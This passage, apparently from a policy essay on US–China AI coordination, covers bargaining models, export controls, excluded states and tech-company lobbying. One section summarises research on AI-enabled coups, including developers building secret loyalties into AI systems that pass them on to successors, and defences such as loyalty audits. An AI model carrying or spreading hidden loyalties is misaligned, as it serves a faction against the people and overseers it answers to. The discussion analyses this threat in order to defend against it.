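Democratic control would give people a way to replace the authority's leaders, but member countries would have to agree on how to count votes. China and India together have about 35% of the world's people, and the United States has about 4%. Many Americans would not feel safe under an elected assembly with seats allocated by population, and China's government might not allow the competitive elections it would need. If each country had one vote instead, small countries could outvote those with most of the world's people.

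Warrants would protect people well as long as dangerous AI needed large data centres, because an inspector would have to show a judge evidence, such as missing chips or unexplained electricity use, before searching a site. Warrants would protect people less if a home computer were enough, because the authorities might have no evidence until it was too late. Bostrom quotes a writer named Sanchez, who warns about cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took over.

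Another safeguard would be to divide control of the surveillance system. Bostrom suggests that several independent parties should have to give permission before it could operate, and that each official should see only the information needed for a decision. A would-be dictator would then have to win over or deceive all the parties. This is stronger than a written promise, but it works only if the parties stay independent, and the authority's leaders would have an interest in choosing them.

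### How a race could also end in one ruler

The fear of dictatorship is also an argument against racing. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, the winner could become the global dictator that opponents of a treaty fear. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a large enough lead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up. He added that a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top) might share the benefits more fairly if it were created by agreement beforehand than if the winner created it.

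Caplan disputed this in an exchange with Bostrom. He thought modern communications would prevent anyone from monopolising a breakthrough for long enough to rearrange world politics. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models supports him so far, but his case would be weaker if AI systems took over AI research and the leader's advantage began to grow.

A dictator could also emerge inside the leading country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove a long-standing check on power, the need for other people's cooperation. Bostrom notes that the Soviet hardliners who attempted a coup in August 1991 held all three briefcases that controlled the country's nuclear weapons. The coup still failed, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines used in place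 of those troops would refuse such an order only if their developers had built them to do so.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could have the army and civil service adopt AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A developer could build secret loyalties into its AI systems, which might pass them on when they help train their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons. No one has carried out a coup in any of these ways, so the evidence consists of past coups and forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

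Proposed safeguards include building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. An AI race makes each of these harder, because developers have less time for audits and governments have more reason to keep their best systems secret and to bring them quickly into the armed forces.

A treaty could allow for these safeguards, but a badly designed one could increase the danger. If states put all advanced AI into one joint project, a group that captured the project would face no rival with comparable technology. Plan A leaves each country its own data centres, so a faction that seized power in one country would still face a rival with its own AI. However, that rival could also leave the agreement and race.

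## Unequal power between leading, trailing and excluded states

Two governments that fear the same disaster and trust the same inspectors can still fail to agree, because they also have to settle who will be ahead in AI afterwards. If both stop where they are, the leading state keeps its advantage, but it loses that advantage if the agreement lets the trailing state catch up. Most other countries have no advanced AI industry and little to bargain with.

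### How two states might divide the gains

Suppose the future with AI is worth 100 and the winner of the race gets all of it. Both states think racing carries a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, so the race is worth 60 to them together. If the leader expects to win 80% of the time, racing is worth 48 to it and 12 to the laggard. A deal would carry only a 10% chance of disaster, so it would be worth 90 to them together.

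The deal creates 30 more than the race, and both states gain from any split that gives the leader between 48 and 78. An equal split fails because it gives each state 45, and the leader can expect 48 by racing. If the two states split only the extra 30 equally, the leader would get 63 and the laggard 27. The laggard would then have more than twice what it could expect from the race, but its government would have to defend a treaty that gave its rival more than twice as much as its own country.

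Now suppose that both states think racing carries only a 10% risk and a deal 5%, and that the laggard believes it has an even chance of winning. The leader demands 72 (80% of 90) and the laggard demands 45 (half of 90). Their demands total 117, but a deal is worth only 95.

| | Race 40% dangerous, deal 10% | Race 10% dangerous, deal 5% | Race 10% dangerous, deal 5%, and the laggard expects an even race |
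|---|---|---|---|
| Least the leader will accept | 48 | 72 | 72 |
| Least the laggard will accept | 12 | 18 | 45 |
| Value of the deal | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Left over to share | 30 | 5 | 22 too little |

If the states feared the race more, they could reach a deal despite the laggard's optimism, without having to agree about who is winning. Their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130%, so a deal worth 95 can satisfy both if they put the danger of racing at about 27% or more.

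In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One reason he gave is that each state knows more about its own strength than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it, because a state that looks strong gets better terms. AI companies would find it hard to prove how good their unreleased models are without giving away secrets, and outsiders' estimates differ widely. *America First*, a newsletter post, begins with the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. The Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Clément Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that China could catch up with American developers that year. If two governments each believed the estimate that flattered their own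 country, both would demand too much in negotiations.

The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on superintelligence, *Situational Awareness*, argues for something close to this. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that automated labour could raise growth to tens of percent a year. Within a decade, the leading countries' economies would dwarf the others, and their robot factories could build weapons in overwhelming numbers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a drone also needs minerals, factories and engineers, and that one country might have the best model while another uses AI in more of its industry. If the loser kept 45 of the 100, the governments in the last column would demand 47.7 and 45, a total of 92.7, and they could agree. The belief that the winner takes everything can therefore block a deal even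 if the danger stays the same.

### Why a bargain may not last

Fearon's second answer is the commitment problem. Two states may find terms that suit both today, but if one expects to grow stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later.

Suppose the states in the first column sign the deal that gives the leader 63 and the laggard 27. During the agreement the laggard catches up, until it would win a race half the time. Racing is now worth 30 to it, so it threatens to leave unless it gets more. If the two again share the extra 30 equally, each ends up with 45. A leader that saw this coming would refuse to sign, even if nobody cheated or misjudged the danger, because it could get 48 by racing while it was ahead.

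The problem is worse when the danger is small. If racing is 10% dangerous and a deal is 5% dangerous, a laggard that has caught up will demand at least 45. That leaves the leader with at most 50, less than the 72 that racing today is worth to it.

The trailing state has a similar fear, that if the leader built superintelligence first, nobody could make the leader keep an earlier promise to share the benefits. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China.

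Most forecasts suggest that time favours China, at least in hardware. The United States has about five times as much AI compute as China by the UN panel's figures, and about seven times as much by Epoch AI's. Its best models have been only about seven months ahead of China's on average. The two countries are closer in investment. Chatham House puts China's expected AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, though the American figure leaves out government money.

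China's main weakness is its chip industry. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China may make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls firmly and extends them to key equipment. Plan A, an agreement proposed by the same organisation, would delay superintelligence for a decade or more, so China could become independent of American chips while it was still in force. An American negotiator who accepts this forecast has reason to think the United States will never again be as far ahead as it is now.

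A freeze on both training and chip production would keep the balance of power between the United States and China fixed, so neither would gain a reason to reopen the agreement. But China would have to accept the American lead for as long as the freeze lasted. An agreement that let China catch up could be stable once the two were level. It would be harder to maintain before then, while the United States could still expect to win a race but knew its chances were falling.

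Plan A tries to solve the commitment problem by putting Chinese data centres in Canada, near the United States, and American ones in Mongolia, near China. Either side could then destroy the other's computers if the agreement collapsed. Friedman thinks this could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive a first strike, which gives their owners time to think, but a government that expected to lose its data centres might seize or attack the other side's first. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with a say.

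### The naval ratio of 1922

Rivals have signed an openly unequal deal before. The Washington Naval Treaty fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan wanted seven tenths of the American total but accepted six tenths, because the United States could have outbuilt it in an open race. In return, the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates and knew the lowest ratio they could accept, which removed the uncertainty that Fearon describes.

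The treaty shows that a trailing state will sometimes accept an inferior position if the alternative is worse, and that a concession of another kind can help. It also illustrates the commitment problem. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, their influence grew, and Japan demanded equality before giving notice in 1934 that it was withdrawing from the treaty.

Navies could also turn to other weapons, such as cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, when the treaty limited their battleships. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case in which major powers had held back a powerful military technology without having a substitute. If advanced AI has no substitute, leading and trailing states would both give up more by limiting it than the naval powers did. The lack of a precedent does not make an agreement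 impossible, however, and few earlier weapons posed a risk of escaping from the country that built them.

### Chip controls and the charge of monopoly

The United States already tries to stop the balance of power from shifting by banning sales of the most advanced chips to China. The best chip that China may buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier. Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to prevent this.

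ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify who uses their chips. Exporters also need extra licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

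The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026). Scott Bessent's Treasury is therefore responsible for both the restrictions and much of the AI dialogue with China. The rule took effect the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

The next day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and breaking with what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Xi still met Trump that week and, by Bessent's account, agreed with him on human involvement in military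 decisions. So the restrictions did not prevent a modest agreement, although they may have made Beijing less willing to believe American promises.

In the bargaining example, controls change the terms of a deal without making it impossible. If they raised the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the leader would demand 54 instead of 48 and the laggard 6 instead of 12. The deal would still create an extra 30. Controls could even make a deal easier, because slowing the laggard's rise would give the leader less reason to race while it was ahead.

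In a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic similarly argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States has defended its advantage in compute. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) had called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the American newsletter ChinAI compares the company's view to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions it considers unfounded, the first being that transformative AI will arrive within two years. That date matters a great deal. The AI Futures Project, which also expected rapid progress in 2027 and 2028, concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come only in the 2030s.

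Controls also encourage the trailing state to stop depending on the leader. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the delay, controls give the United States an advantage until China catches up.

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for both a slowdown and tighter export controls on China, and Chinese officials paid most attention to the controls. It proposed that companies open themselves to outside evaluators, and that democracies agree on limits and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. It also asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. Amodei believed that such measures could "widen America's lead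 significantly over the next 3-5 years".

The two proposals fit together in Amodei's reasoning. As Bauschard explains it, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. A larger lead therefore gives them more time to work on safety. From Beijing, however, the same plan looks like an American safety programme that depends on holding China back. Amodei repeated the combination in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

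China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated an executive's personal post as White House policy. Two months later, the US government restricted remote access. This made the ministry's reading look less far-fetched, but it is not evidence that Amodei directs American policy, because Congress had been considering such a restriction since 2025. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who argue that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the aim of containing China.

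Beijing's charge that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry" exaggerates the current American position. Chinese developers give away capable models. Global Times puts their downloads at more than 10 billion, and ABC News notes that American companies have begun to use them. The charge is more accurate about American aims, since officials say openly that they want to stay ahead and to deny China the best chips. Both sides also have commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, and Chinese companies would profit if the chip controls ended.

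### Whether any terms could suit both capitals

Friedman sees the division of gains as the main flaw in Plan A, because the terms that would attract China are the ones the United States is most likely to reject, and vice versa. He argues that better inspections would not help, because checking whether a state is keeping an agreement doesn't give it a reason to keep accepting the terms.

The two governments would have to decide who keeps the lead, who sees the most advanced research, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the armed forces. An American president would also need the Senate's consent for a formal treaty and money from Congress. Companies could sue, and the president's promises might not survive the next election. China's government can commit itself more quickly, but outsiders find it harder to check whether the Party is keeping its word.

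The leader cannot stay ahead if the laggard catches up, but in the first column of the table the leader's need for 48 and the laggard's need for 12 can both be met. Whether terms acceptable to both exist depends on how dangerous the two governments think the race is and how far they disagree about who would win it, and Friedman estimates neither. His objection is strongest if the governments want rank itself, because only one state can be first, however safe the world becomes.

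Some of the compensation could also come from concessions on other issues, as it did in 1922. With an equal split, the leader gets only 3 less than it could expect from racing. Trump and Xi are already negotiating over tariffs on some $30 billion of each other's goods, and concessions there or on other disputes could make up a small difference, but not a large one. A government that believed superintelligence would decide everything else would not give up its lead for lower tariffs.

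Friedman still sees some hope for cooperation. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, such as relief from export controls that lasts only while China meets agreed conditions. Small steps ease the commitment problem because neither side gives up much before seeing how the other behaves. But they would take years, and advocates who expect superintelligence soon doubt that there is time.

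### Why a laggard may welcome an enforced tie

A freeze keeps the leader ahead only if each side has to stop where it is. Most proposals would set a common ceiling, so the laggard could keep working after the leader had stopped, until it reached the same level. If China stayed about seven months behind until the United States stopped, and then continued at the same pace, it would catch up in about seven months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets the ceiling so low that both countries have already passed it.

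A laggard has good reason to want this. In the example, racing is worth 12 to the laggard, while an equal split is worth 45. If it races, it has a 12% chance of winning safely, a 48% chance of living under a rival with superintelligence and a 40% chance of disaster. An enforced tie would rule out a win for either side and cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%.

But the tie has to be enforceable. With five to seven times as many chips, the United States could pull ahead again soon after leaving the agreement, as long as the chips still worked. China might therefore insist on limiting the number of chips as well as training. The United States would then have to give up the part of its lead that is hardest to rebuild. A trailing state that expected to produce its own chips in the 2030s might also prefer to wait and negotiate from a stronger position.

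There are two arguments that the United States needs no such bargain. *America First* raises the possibility that it could slow down alone, since China may be too far behind to overtake it. That would avoid disputes over terms, but it could last only as long as the lead, and researchers would have to solve the safety problems in that time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety rules would cost too little to matter in the race. If so, both countries could adopt such rules without an agreement. But this argument is about domestic regulation, and a ban on training larger models would slow a country's AI development far more.

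### States outside the race

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries, the members of the G7, took part in all of them and 118 countries took part in none. Most of the 118 were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

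Participation has widened since then. Every UN member can join the Global Dialogue that met in Geneva in July 2026, 37 countries belong to the organisation that China founded in Shanghai, and 92 countries and international organisations have signed the Delhi Declaration. At least 101 of the UN's 193 members have still not signed the declaration. None of these bodies or texts limits advanced AI, and the talks most likely to do so have only two participants.

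Compute is spread even more unevenly than seats at diplomatic talks. Countries other than the United States and China have between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI compute in total, depending on the estimate. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Companies and universities in the other countries have to rent computing power abroad, usually from American or Chinese firms.

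A country in this position has almost nothing to threaten others with. It cannot win the race, so it would gain from any agreement that reduced the danger, even one that gave it no share of the benefits. The leading states know this and can leave it out. Chatham House describes how many poorer governments therefore ask for chips, data and training before they ask for rules. It adds that middle powers, which are influential but not dominant countries such as Canada and South Korea, have also lost interest in strict rules because they worry about being cut off from the best technology. Advocates of limits on AI cannot assume that countries outside the race will support them, since a developing country may see such limits as rules that rich countries wrote after getting ahead.

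Poorer countries would have more bargaining power if an agreement depended on their help. Chips can move to any country with electricity and a network connection, so companies could avoid an agreement that covered only the United States and China by moving their chips elsewhere. The five countries in the November rule already matter to Washington for this reason. So far it has dealt with them through licences, which restrict what their companies can buy and offer those countries nothing in return.

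The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered better terms, giving states that gave up nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that the system spreads the benefits of nuclear energy as well as limiting the weapons, and they consider non-proliferation, combined with norms on use, the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong historical precedent. An AI version could give countries access to medical or educational AI if they agreed not to build the most dangerous systems. But unless the leading states accepted limits too, it would permanently divide the world into states allowed to have advanced AI and states forbidden to have it.

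### Whether a smaller group could act first

If the United States and China cannot agree, some advocates want a smaller group to begin. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June 2026, called for democracies to start by coordinating regulation, sharing chips with trusted partners and restricting access for adversaries. Such a group would include the countries that dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so its rules could affect everyone. Its members could also share secrets more easily than rivals can.

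Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed group would lack access to some of the dangerous sites that inspectors need to see, and that countries are less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people everywhere, and countries with weak health systems would suffer most, yet Ryan finds that developing countries appear in the essay only once, as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and wants a body that no single coalition controls to have the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

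Ryan's nuclear comparison supports only part of this. Wide membership gives an institution legitimacy, but one powerful member can still stop it from acting. The International Atomic Energy Agency includes rivals, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that great powers have never submitted to inspections as intrusive as those it carries out elsewhere. Ryan also acknowledges that negotiators worked for years on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

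Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that the order cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's best models came one day after Amodei's essay appeared. The order covered allies as well as rivals. An American-led group of trusted partners would need to bind the United States before its other members could rely on it.

The groups that have formed so far are based more on supply chains than on democracy. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, the American-led group for chips and minerals, as a "coalition of capabilities" whose members exchange economic benefits. Its members include Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy. Shared economic interests may hold such a group together better than shared values, but they also give its members a reason to build more AI.

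Middle powers could also act without Washington. At Davos in January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that unless they combined they would have to accept terms that others set. In principle they have considerable leverage over AI. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory they need. If these governments withheld supplies from any country that refused limits on AI, racing would become slower and more expensive for both the leading and the trailing state.

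Doing so would be very risky for them. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and their largest companies earn much of their income from the AI boom. Members of Congress already want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on China, so the pressure on these suppliers is mostly to follow Washington. Friedman expects them to use their position to bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the industry. Middle powers could more safely begin together by paying for research on verification and agreeing on common tests for dangerous models, which would leave Washington and Beijing fewer details to settle if they ever wanted a deal.

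## Technology companies' power over democratic decisions

Private companies build almost all advanced AI, so a treaty between governments to limit it would restrict some of the world's richest businesses. Many advocates of such limits suspect these businesses of using their influence to prevent them.

Companies have three kinds of leverage over a government. They have direct leverage when they lobby officials, pay for election campaigns or exchange staff with government. They have structural leverage when a government depends on them for compute, expertise, economic growth or defence, which gives it a reason not to harm them even without lobbying. They have leverage over ideas when they shape what officials and voters believe, for example that any limit on American AI would let China win.

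People move between government and the technology industry in both directions. Michael Kratsios, who rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm and for Scale AI before he joined Trump's second administration. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first AI summit as British prime minister in 2023, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic two years later. Neither career shows that anyone traded a policy for a job. But people who spend years in an industry may sincerely come to share their colleagues' views, which gives the industry influence over ideas without any such trade.

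Governments' dependence on companies is easiest to see in research, where a government may have to ask the company that built a new model whether it is dangerous. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. An earlier draft of the essay (Chesterman, 2025) also reported that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than universities', and that about 70% of new AI PhDs now go to industry, up from about 20% two decades ago.

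### The "technopolar" thesis

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued that technology companies had already taken over part of the role of states. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who advises businesses on political risk, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the start-up Inflection AI at the time. They called the emerging order "technopolar" because companies in it hold a kind of power over their digital territory that only states used to have.

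In Bremmer and Suleyman's account, a few companies outside China decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. These companies guard their methods, so officials cannot fully understand what they are trying to regulate. Lawmakers are also slow. The European Union needed a decade or more to write its main rules for internet platforms, and AI changes much faster than those platforms did. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore expected these companies to determine AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever Brussels or Washington did. They wanted the companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, but without the rights of states.

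Events since then support only part of this. In June 2026 a single order from the US commerce secretary stopped Anthropic for eighteen days from offering its newest models to foreigners, and a company that a government can stop so easily is not sovereign. But the order covered only who could use the finished models. Anthropic had already decided to build them, and no American law required it to ask permission first.

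Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, reaches a similar conclusion and is warier of the companies. He compares them to the East India Company, which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army. His earlier Just Security article, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, gives three reasons why so much talk about governing AI has led to so little action. Power has moved from public to private hands, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and international institutions are bad at solving problems that need everyone's cooperation. As a result, the companies that could restrain AI have little interest in doing so, and the public has hardly any leverage despite its strong interest in restraint.

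Chesterman sees two ways to bring the companies under international rules. Governments could give them a role in making the rules, or break them up. The first is difficult because organisations such as the United Nations are built for states. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in 2024, could only encourage the private sector to obey the law. Breaking up the companies would reduce their political power, but adding competitors could make the race more dangerous, as in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. A third possibility is nationalisation. Britain ended the East India Company's rule in 1858 and took over its territories and armies, but Chesterman finds no appetite today for nationalising AI companies.

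### The argument that companies stand in the way

The advocates' suspicion can be written as an argument:

1. AI companies gain from having no binding limits.
2. They can sway the governments whose consent matters.
3. Without their influence, those governments would agree on limits.
4. The companies' power is therefore what prevents global coordination.

Barnett expects the leaders of AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against milder rules. He gives the usual reason, which is that they reached their positions partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and they can expect enormous personal rewards from building it even if the risk to everyone else is high.

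In 2026, however, many of these people asked for limits. By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. The plans all included independent testing and a body led by the United States, but differed on the US government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Later that month, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but did not ask them to do so.

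On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other leading laboratories backed it within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint appeals, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. At the end of the month the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, under which they would police themselves.

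In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors, and controls on the overall pace. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

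These statements do not refute the first premise, because a company can want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. A company in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would benefit from a law that bound all its competitors. It would keep racing until that law existed, and this would not be hypocritical.

The proposals are also narrow in scope. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. These executives also do not speak for the whole industry. A chip company would lose orders under a cap on compute, even if the cap made its customers safer. The first premise is therefore true of some companies and some limits, but not in general.

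### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until March and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the companies want regulation because it would serve them. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him objecting that the audits and evaluators in the November plan are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses now use.

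Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Chesterman, who wants more regulation, suspects that the largest companies ask for rules partly to raise their competitors' costs.

Critics on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Berkowitz suggests that the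 companies might also be asking for moderate rules to avoid harsher ones, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make the most advanced AI illegal.

Some critics accuse technology companies of using their influence over policy to avoid regulation, while others accuse them of using it to get regulation passed. Both can be right, since some companies oppose regulation and others seek it, and a company can call for a national law while fighting a particular bill. Both groups of critics assume that elected officials will end up doing what the companies want.

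A company's motives for supporting a rule are hard to prove, but it is easier to judge whom the rule would hurt. Mandatory audits for every developer would hurt small ones most, which fits Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards. A cap on the largest training runs would be much less useful for capture, because it would stop the leading companies first and let the others catch up, just as a common ceiling would let China catch up. The leaders might still welcome a cap because they could keep selling their existing models without paying for ever more expensive successors.

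Sacks would rely instead on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Europe has chosen a strict version for software, which applies from 9 December, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability works well for ordinary accidents but poorly for catastrophes, because nobody can collect more than a company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. It would ignore the other 95% of the expected damage, and if the catastrophe was human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Sacks's position makes more sense if such catastrophes are very unlikely, and he does think the fears are exaggerated, saying "I think this is becoming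 a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

### What the companies' money has bought

The second premise is that companies can sway governments. Evidence that they try does not prove that they succeed. Federal disclosures show that Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent about $24 million on lobbying in Washington in 2024, while OpenAI spent about $1.8 million, up from $260,000 the year before. Campaign money is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

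These sums show what the donors hoped for. Showing that a company changed a decision is harder, because one would have to know what the government would have decided otherwise, and there is nearly always another explanation for the decision.

| Decision | What many AI companies wanted | Result | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI safety bill, 2024 | A veto | The governor vetoed it | He objected that it judged models by size instead of use |
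| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, 2025 | Approval by Congress | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | State officials in both parties opposed it |
| US midterm elections, 2026 | Victories for friendly candidates | Industry-backed groups did poorly | AI decided few races |
| EU rules for high-risk AI, 2026 | A delay | Lawmakers postponed the rules to 2027 and 2028 | Technical standards were late |

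Opposition from technology companies may have weakened California's AI rules, but it did not prevent them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic cautiously accepted the final version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

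Companies have lobbied hardest for a federal law that would override such state laws. This matters for global coordination because state laws contain most of the binding American rules on AI safety, and overriding them before Congress passes its own would leave almost none in force. After the Senate's vote in 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another attempt in Congress, a draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House that would suspend state rules for three years. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about advanced AI.

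*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A legislator who accepts this argument for a single national law could vote as lobbyists want for reasons unrelated to donations. But despite the donations, the president's support and a reasonable argument, no federal override of state rules had passed by early December.

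The industry's groups also did poorly in the November elections, while groups that favour safety did well, according to an analysis by Transformer. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, although it would still need Trump's signature. The industry's defeat is good evidence that its spending could not decide this election, but weaker evidence that spending has no effect, because legislators who fear a well-funded opponent may drop a bill long before anyone votes.

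The industry's clearest success has been in Europe. In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies asked the European Union to delay parts of its AI Act by two years. A year later, according to The National Law Review, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and in some cases to August 2028. The European Commission's own reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Governments across Europe were also worried about slow growth, and governments with that worry may give companies what they want without much lobbying. The postponed duties concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while the separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place.

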